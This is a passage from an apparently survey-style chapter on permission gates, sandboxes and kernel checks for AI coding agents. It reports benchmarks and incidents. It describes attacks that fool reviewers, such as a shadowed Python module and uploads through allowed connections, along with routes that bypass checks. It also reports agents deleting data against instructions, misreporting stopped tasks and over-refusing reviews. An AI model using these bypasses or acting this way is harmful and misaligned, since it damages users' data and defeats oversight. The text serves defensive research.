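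A rule can also mean something slightly different from the sentence it came from. The airline's policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another clause allows those passengers to upgrade their cabin. The compiled rule blocked both changes because the agent makes them with the same tool. In the travel setting, the policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event. The rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change, so an injected hotel booking got onto the calendar.

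Du and colleagues avoid some of this work by deriving part of the policy from past sessions. Their system, RATION, groups similar tasks and records which tools they used and how many calls and tokens they took. A model also extracts limits from the user's request, such as a recipient or a maximum amount. While the agent works, fixed code stops any call that breaks one of those limits or uses an unexpected tool. If a session makes more calls or uses more tokens than 95% of similar sessions, RATION holds the next call and asks the agent to reconsider.

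RATION cut the attack success rate on DTap from 38.7% to 16.5% and left task success almost unchanged, at 80.4%. Attacks designed against RATION raised the attack success rate in DTap's telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mainly by altering tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. Restoring the original descriptions before each run brought the rate down to 1.2%.

RATION also did well in a small test with no attacker. When a web address the user had asked for returned a "not found" error, an undefended agent often tried other addresses that nobody had asked it to visit. It acted unsafely in 83% of runs, compared with 75% under tool filtering, 58% under Progent and none under RATION. This behavior is close to an overeager action, and the result suggests that a gate's effectiveness depends more on having the right limit than on there being an attacker to detect.

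A rule that the agent may delete only branches the user has named would have helped the programmer who typed "clean up old branches". The user named none, so the gate would have denied the deletion, and the agent would have had to list the branches and ask. The user would have had to answer one question, and the colleagues' work would have been saved, provided that somebody had written the rule beforehand and the harness sent every deletion through the gate. A rule that defined "old" as, say, untouched for 90 days would have allowed the agent to delete a branch that a colleague still needed.

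## Models and people who approve each tool call

Rules fail in cases nobody foresaw, so many coding agents ask for a decision on each risky call. At first the user decided, by clicking "approve" before a command ran. Claude Code and Codex can now let a second language model decide. This feature in Claude Code, called auto mode, became the default on several plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

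### From tool call to verdict in auto mode

Many calls never reach the reviewing model. The harness runs a call without review if it uses a tool on a fixed list of read-only tools, such as file search, if the user's own rules allow it, or if it edits files inside the project folder. However, auto mode ignores user rules that are broad enough to let the agent avoid review altogether. For example, it ignores a rule that allows every command starting with `python`, because a Python script can do almost anything. Narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply.

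The reviewing model judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. If the agent proposes to delete branches on the shared server, the review goes as follows:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls, the delete command and a fixed set of instructions.
2. The model answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs.
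3. If it flags the command, the model reads the same prompt again with a new final instruction that asks for careful reasoning. It compares the command with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorized it.
4. If the model still decides to block, the harness withholds the command and returns the reason to the agent.

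The quick filter saves compute because most calls need only one token of output. The reasoned review uses less compute than it otherwise would because the system has already processed nearly all of the prompt.

The model is instructed to judge a command by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the model should judge the script's contents. It should treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches" therefore does not permit a batch deletion on a shared server, which is one of the cases Anthropic says it designed auto mode to block. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the model should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

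Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. If no user is present, as in an automated overnight job, the harness ends the session after repeated denials.

Agents that delegate work to other agents need extra checks. Inside the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so any delegated task would look authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts. When the second agent finishes, auto mode also reviews its full list of actions, in case something the agent read diverted it from its task.

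### What the reviewer cannot read

Anthropic hides the agent's prose and the tool results from the reviewer so that neither can mislead it. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it saw them, perhaps because a longer record gave the agent's account more influence. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

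It may also be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in a project file. The command can delete temporary files and rebuild the program in one project, but delete the source code and its history in another. The researchers built a gate called Caper that runs each command first in a sealed container with no network access. Caper lists what the command changed, which secrets it read and what it tried to contact, and a language model uses that list to decide whether to block the command. If the command is blocked, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

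The test used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. With auto mode reviewing the tool calls, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer, the figure fell to 6.9%. The agent in both tests was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewing model was GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results are better evidence about judging commands by their text than about how auto mode performs with Anthropic's own models.

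Showing the reviewing model a command's effects also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that read the whole conversation without the list of effects blocked 61.8% of the twins, while Caper blocked 1.0%. A decision took about three seconds either way. But Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. A command to delete branches on a shared server would show up as a failed connection, and the reviewing model would have to infer the command's intended effect from the text.

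Anthropic has begun to give its reviewer some facts of this kind. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the reviewer receives the current state of the project. Before the agent uploads code, auto mode checks whether the destination is public.

### The March 2026 results

The error rates given earlier for Anthropic's gate are for both stages together, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewing model. Anthropic also measured the quick filter alone on the same cases.

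| Stage | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter, then reasoned review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned review examines only the calls that the quick filter flagged, and it can release them. It therefore lowers false alarms but cannot catch harmful calls that the filter missed. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, it cut the number blocked from about 850 to 40. It also released some of the overeager actions that the filter had caught, and these account for more than half of the final 17% miss rate.

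If 10 calls in 10,000 were harmful, adding the reasoned review to the quick filter would let through about one more harmful call but prevent about 810 false alarms. That is probably worthwhile for an agent that works for hours, since the quick filter alone would block one harmless call in twelve.

The sample of 52 overeager actions is small, and it leaves out any that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

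### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can edit project files and run local commands without asking. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that judges only requests to go beyond those limits, such as running commands that need wider permissions, making blocked network requests, editing files elsewhere on the machine or visiting a new website.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI reports roughly 200 times fewer stops overall.

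The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal traffic, so it rarely gets in the way, but a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. In a hard set of monitoring tests, it caught 96.1% of runs, with a run counted as caught if the reviewer rejected at least one action in it. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI does not present it as a guarantee.

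Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's reads tool results and the agent's visible messages. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing facts with read-only commands. This access lets it find out who owns a branch, for example, but also exposes it to text an attacker may have planted.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse.

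### Permission the user never spelled out

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer misjudged what the user had consented to, not how dangerous the action was. Suppose a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the shared history of a branch. The user asked for a cleanup but didn't agree to erase history. In other cases, the reviewer took approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

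Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel jobs or restart services. Each task put things the agent could touch close to things it had to leave alone. The reviewer allowed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. In the branch tasks, it allowed 17 of 22 out-of-scope deletions. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

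In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers blocked authorized actions about as often as unauthorized ones, so they showed little ability to tell the two apart.

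Most of these errors occurred because neither the user's request nor any tool result stated the limit that the action broke, such as a rule that the user could delete only their own files. This was true of 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions. The researchers then stated the limits in a sentence added to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
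| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from the first run because the models don't always give the same answer. Across three rounds, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 missed one action in 24, but only because it refused every request for a reasoned review and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. As a result, false alarms on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

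Giving the reviewer tool results helped once the requests stated the limits. Across ten model setups given the same test, misses fell from 9% to 2%. For commands that cancel a job by its number, they fell from 60% to 4%, because only an earlier tool result showed who owned the job. Withholding tool results, as Anthropic does, therefore measurably increases misses, though Yang and colleagues did not test results that contain an attacker's text.

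In another kind of error, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it rated as medium risk and recognized as having little authorization, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Telling the agents the limits before they started produced the largest improvement. In 384 new runs, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. A user who typed "delete my local branches that are already merged" might need the reviewer much less. But these runs used only complete and correct limits, and real users will sometimes forget one.

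### Attacks on the reviewers

Anthropic ran or commissioned several tests before making auto mode the default. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context about the code and where it could go. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

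Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) points out that developers also have to choose when to block. A reviewer can block a risky change when the agent writes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops work that might never have done harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch a harmful change.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time even without a gate, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not target the gate.

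The same test is better evidence for Auto-review. In Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review and its sandbox appear to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards that might have done better.

Weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack designed for auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. According to Willison (2026), the attack gets Claude Code to download and unpack an archive, then run code that imports Python's standard `base64` module. That module imports another called `struct`, and Python runs a file named `struct.py` from the archive instead of the real module. The command looks routine and does not name the file that contains the harmful code. In a few runs, Claude noticed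 the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the cleanup command.

### Approval fatigue

The usual alternative to these reviewers is a person, and people often approve requests without reading them closely. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they consider plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

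*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than developers who didn't, so knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people review actions closely.

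Some users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script contains.

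For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. A reviewing model that counts past approvals as consent could therefore approve a call because the user had approved similar ones without paying attention.

Anthropic's largest comparison of people with auto mode involved 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had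 approved, and the reverse happened in six. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

The testers had little reason to worry about someone else's test environment and might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, in flagged real sessions, Anthropic also found less serious unrequested harm under auto mode than under manual approval.

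People have done much better in smaller experiments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked volunteers to judge requests from an office agent and varied how much information the prompt contained.

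| Study and form of approval | People | Requests that should be blocked | Share blocked |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, coding tasks | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the consequence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The studies differ in many ways, but the share of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. Someone who finds half the requests suspicious has reason to stay alert. A programmer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a dangerous one, so everyday performance could be closer to Anthropic's figure.

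The people in Yan's study also approved some actions because they liked them. Nearly all let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. The study counts this as a failure to block, just like letting the assistant read private messages.

In another version of the study, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of them. The protection from referring uncertain calls to a person therefore depends on how carefully that person checks them. Auto mode avoids this weakness by denying the call without consulting the user and instructing the agent to find another way.

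### Careful approval of high-stakes actions

A person still has one advantage over any reviewing model because they know what they meant. The programmer who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether that included branches on the shared server. Misjudging this kind of consent was the main cause of auto mode's misses. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and advises users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

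The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that careful review requires knowing the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file. An ordinary approval prompt shows only the proposed email. The experiment's improved prompt repeats the user's restriction and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps where that happened.

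People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt and 24.2% with the improved one. With the improved prompt, their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and they approved 85.8% of legitimate requests instead of 91.7%. A plain list of past steps accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals, cutting them to 32.5%. The further improvement from stating the consequence could be due to chance.

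At 33 seconds each, a person would need more than six and a half hours to check all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, but less than two minutes to check the three that reached a person. The reviewer had already denied those three. A person would never see a harmful action that the reviewer mistakenly approved.

High-stakes actions therefore need to go to a person based on the type of action, regardless of the reviewing model's verdict. Claude Code lets users write "ask" rules for particular commands, and auto mode applies the user's permission rules before the reviewing model runs. A team could write such a rule for deletions on the shared server, payments and changes to live systems, and leave the rest to the reviewing model. In Yan's results, a group that wrote its own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 and then blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, which suggests that teams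 should avoid making these rules too broad.

For the branch cleanup, the prompt would also have to show the user, along with the delete command, that the branches are on the shared server, who last worked on each one and whether their work exists anywhere else.

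## Actions that never pass the check

An action gate checks a tool call once, before it runs. Suppose the coding agent asks to start a program that syncs changes from the programmer's machine to the shared server. The programmer reads the command, finds it reasonable and approves it. The command finishes within a second, but the program keeps running in the background. An hour later the programmer deletes some local branches, and the program deletes the same branches from the server, where colleagues still need them. Even a gate that never makes a mistake would not have checked this deletion, because the agent made no new tool call.

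*AuthorityLens* (2026) documents a case in Codex where a background worker kept running after the command that started it had ended and Codex had released the process. A later approval can permit a new command, but it can't change the permissions of a process that is already running.

Telling the agent to stop may not help either. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that an agent can report a task as stopped while its process keeps running, because the task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the process. Codex did better than the other two on this test and stopped the right process.

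Some of an agent's actions can continue even during a pause for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six frameworks for building agents, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, if one step contained both an approval request and another action, the other action took effect during the pause, and a rejection came too late to stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models on tasks written to make it possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not occur.

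Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action until someone decides whether to allow it. The gate blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if every action goes through it.

### Fifteen routes and eight arrangements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) sets out to measure which actions go through a check. It lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect. Some are ordinary tool calls, sent over the web or to a program on the same machine. Others include shell commands, direct network connections and work the agent hands to a second agent.

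They then compared eight arrangements of checks. One has no check. Three use a gateway, which sits between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. Three put a check inside the harness, and one of these also has a gateway. The last puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network.

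To test an arrangement, guardscope replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness, without a language model, so every run attempts the same things. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. The software compares that record with the check's own log and puts each action in one of three classes:

- **Checked:** the action reached a point where the check could evaluate it.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without reaching such a point.
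- **Prevented:** something other than the check, such as a network block, stopped the action.

"Checked" doesn't mean that the check made the right decision. A gate that approved everything could still have perfect coverage.

According to the analysis, five of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement except the one in the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's own code performs directly
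- requests to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on
- jobs that the agent leaves with a scheduler or another long-running service
- background processes that outlive the command that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Combining a gateway with a check inside the harness doesn't cover any of these, because the actions reach neither.

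However, the 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes. Of the five routes on this list, they used only direct operations. The claims about the other four, including background processes, rest on analysis of how the systems are built. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of routes in discussion with two AI models, so it may also be incomplete.

The runs confirmed the predictions for the routes they used. With both a gateway and the harness's own permission checks, all seven tool calls were checked, but eight other actions, including writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without being checked. In another arrangement, blocking direct network access prevented two actions that would otherwise have bypassed the gateway.

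### Coverage and meaning

A check in the kernel covers the most routes but has the least information about what an action means. The counts below come from the analysis and exclude routes whose coverage depends on how an operator connects the system.

| Position of the check | Routes checked, out of 15 | What the check receives |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gateway | 1, or 3 if local tools also go through it | The full content of each request |
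| Inside the harness | 5 | Usually the tool's name, its arguments and the session so far |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of each process |

If the agent deleted a branch from the shared server, a gateway could read the branch's name in the request. The kernel would handle an encrypted connection much like the one for listing branches. The kernel also handles activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

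Real kernel checks cover less than their position allows. ActPlane, the one that Toyoda and colleagues tested, allowed six of the 15 actions, denied one and missed the other eight, which were all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it does not monitor. ActPlane and the checks on tool calls covered different actions, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm the extra coverage catches. They took 38 rules based on the instruction files of real software projects, such as a requirement to run the tests before saving a change to the project's history. They replayed 114 sequences of actions that broke a rule and 76 that didn't. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three systems that checked tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The difference came mainly from commands inside scripts and other programs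 that looked harmless from outside.

ActPlane slowed a typical agent workload by 1.9% and a heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%. It also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, nearly always because a language model had translated the written rule too broadly. Agents went on to comply after 98% of detections when they received an explanation of why the kernel had refused the action, compared with 31% when they received only a generic refusal.

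### Judging system calls in context

Another way to add meaning is to give a language model the system call together with the user's task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a gate that does this for coding agents. Before the kernel carries out a system call, the model judges whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary the call appears, the more confidence in its safety the gate requires. A separate network gateway supplies the web address and content of each request, which the kernel alone could not provide.

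In one test, a tool that was supposed to check a code patch also tried to delete a system file. The tool call looked harmless, and the tool returned the expected result. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the rest of the tool run, so the agent finished its task. AgentSentinel, an existing monitor that stops a program after a suspicious event, also detected the deletion, but only after the file had been deleted.

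An average task produced about 28,000 decisions of this kind. Asking the model about each would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13. AgentBouncer settles most of them with 60 preset rules for routine operations, reuses earlier decisions within the same task, and asks the model about the remaining eight or so. It added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a task that otherwise took about a minute.

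Across 340 attacks, AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. When not under attack, the agent completed 73% of its tasks, about the same as without AgentBouncer. Applying only the preset rules and refusing everything else stopped every attack but cut task success to 8%. The test did not include adaptive attacks.

Most of the successful attacks did something not clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Some added malicious code to a file that runs when a terminal opens. The model's input identified the file the agent was changing but did not include the new text.

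A developer also has to count the routes a gate covers, because a design that looks complete may not be. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a kernel-level gate for an operating system called Anima OS. An earlier version of the paper claimed the gate covered all 123 routes. The author withdrew that claim after a count inside the running system found 59 routes, of which the gate covered 43.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

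Some defenses prevent harm without judging each action. A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses a program can use, whatever the program is trying to do. By default, a sandboxed shell command in Claude Code can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. It can connect only to approved sites.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system applies the same limits to every process the command starts. The program in the opening example would therefore stay inside the sandbox after the approval ended. If the shared server was not an approved site, the program could not delete anything there.

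In Claude Code, as in Codex, most commands inside the sandbox can run without approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

The same post describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a harmful step among routine instructions. Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a check that compares actions with the user's wishes had little basis for flagging the actions. Blocking outgoing connections or denying Claude access to the credentials would have stopped the leak.

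Narrowly scoped credentials also limit the damage. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which instead receives a token with reduced permissions that lasts for one session. Anthropic can cancel the token without affecting the user's own access.

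Permissions can also expire when a step of the task ends. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), an agent has to pass a new setting from one source file to another. It gets access to the second file only for the step that needs it, and the system refuses any later attempt to use that permission.

### Harm through permitted connections

A network limit, like an allowlist of email addresses, can approve a destination regardless of what the agent sends there. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents through that permitted connection to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by adding a gateway inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

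Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured this tradeoff by giving a coding agent small jobs, some of which involved uploading a status report. They observed no harm when the agent ran in a strict sandbox with no network access, but it completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Every failed run required an upload.

The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to approved destinations. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to the report. Adding a check for lines copied from files of secrets stopped most of the leaks without blocking any harmless uploads, although two attacks in the larger set got a secret past it in a slightly different form. These small tests with one model show that such leaks can happen, but not how often.

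### Setup and lost capability

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. On macOS a user only has to turn it on, but Linux also needs two extra packages, and some versions of Ubuntu need a change to their security settings. Windows users have to run Claude Code inside a Linux environment to use the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, so a team that relies on the sandbox needs to make it mandatory.

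Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks access. The agent's built-in file tools and local tool servers run outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a single boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

The sandbox blocks some ordinary work. Most database programs can't connect from inside it, even to an approved address, because they don't use its network gateway. Users can exempt a tool, but the tool then runs with their full access.

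Stronger isolation brings other problems. Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, nothing worked. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not inspect the virtual machine. They can export logs afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring.

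For the branch cleanup, a team could give the agent a credential that can read the shared server but not delete from it. Neither the agent nor a forgotten background program could then delete a colleague's branch unless it had access to the programmer's own credentials. The agent could still list the old branches, but the programmer would have to delete them personally or issue a second credential that allows deletion and cancel it afterwards.

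## What reported incidents show about action gates and content filters

Incident reports allow a different test of safety checks than benchmarks do, because researchers did not design the harm. In the Replit deletion of July 2025, a larger version of the branch cleanup, an agent with credentials for the live database deleted the data even though the user had forbidden any changes.

In the offline version that Wang and colleagues built, a user reports a broken search page during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. According to a project file, the preview, test and live sites share one database. The tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its fix deletes 1,206 live records.

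Content filters could not have prevented the deletion, because the request is an ordinary bug report, nobody planted any instructions, and the reply comes after the deletion. An action gate would run before the deletion, but it would have to evaluate `make test`, a routine programming command. It could block the command only if it had information about what the tests do to the database, or a rule against running anything that can reach live data during a freeze. Keeping the live credentials away from the agent would protect the data without any need to evaluate the command.

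Models wiped the data in about half of the sessions overall, but results varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 repeated sessions. Codex and Claude Code, tested three times each with other models, asked for permission because of the freeze.

### Harm with and without an attacker

The Replit case is one of 253 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected for a project called ROGUE-AI. They compared each report with the most detailed source available, corrected 76 records, and found two that their sources contradicted. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error.

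The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of the 72 that did damage in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Another 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products people could use, and 76 of those were prompt injections. Published attacks are therefore a poor guide to the harm that users report.

Lost data was the most common damage, in 32 of the 72 cases. The leading causes were acting on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database or recipient (23 cases), and taking a serious step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require (21 cases). Language models assigned these labels. When one relabeled the 72 cases without access to the first labels, the two sets of labels agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. A few of the 62 may be mislabeled, but too few to change the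 majority.

The researchers then built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Nearly all have a control version that removes only the hazard blamed in the report. After each session, ordinary code checks whether files, money or data have gone where they should not. The effect of the hazard is the difference between two harm rates:

effect = (share of sessions with harm when the hazard is present) − (share with harm when it is absent)

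For GPT-5.6-luna, harm occurred in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 control sessions, a difference of about 18 percentage points. Across the five models, the rates were 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% in control sessions.

The paper's headline figure is that 96 of its 108 replications (89%) reproduced the harm, but the five current models did so in only 57. The other 39 successes needed an older or weaker model, more turns, or a product detail missing from the first build.

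| Cause of harm | Replications | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Any, with no attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Instructions in untrusted text | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Malicious or altered tools and packages | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |

Untrusted instructions caused less harm than ordinary hazards for every model, though the difference was negligible for DeepSeek. Attackers were most successful when the user had asked the agent to install their software. In all three sessions of one such case, GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through a server that secretly added another recipient. A detector that looks for departures from the user's request would have difficulty catching this, because the user had asked the agent to install and use the software.

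### Hazards the agents did not name

A reasoning monitor works only if the agent's writing shows some sign of trouble. GPT-5.6-sol, acting as a judge, read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found none in which the agent named the hazard before acting.

In 64 of the sessions, a tool result had already revealed the hazard. In one replication, cloud-stored documents appear on the computer as zero-byte placeholders, and the agent copies the placeholders and then deletes the originals. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. A separate monitoring model might have detected the danger from the same tool results.

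Warnings helped more when they stated the consequence of a hazard. Wang and colleagues tested warnings on the 7 to 11 replications that each model failed most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions without them. In the Replit case, for example, the warning said that the tests drop the live database. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused almost no harm, but other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. When the warnings stated the hazard without its consequence, harm occurred in 58% to 82% of sessions.

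Repeating a rule in the user's message did little to reduce harm, which remained at 67% to 80%. Providing a safe way to do the task, such as a command that runs the tests on a temporary database, also did little unless the user's request mentioned it. When the request did mention it, harm fell to between 17% and 60%.

Some agents went ahead even with a warning. The researchers stopped each of 208 harmful sessions at its first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again after a single change to its context. In 22 of 49 DeepSeek sessions and 15 of 49 Gemini sessions, the model had the evidence and acted anyway, and none of the changes halved the harm. Preventing the harm in those sessions would have required a check that could block the action, because one that could only warn would have failed.

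### Defenses taken from the incident reports

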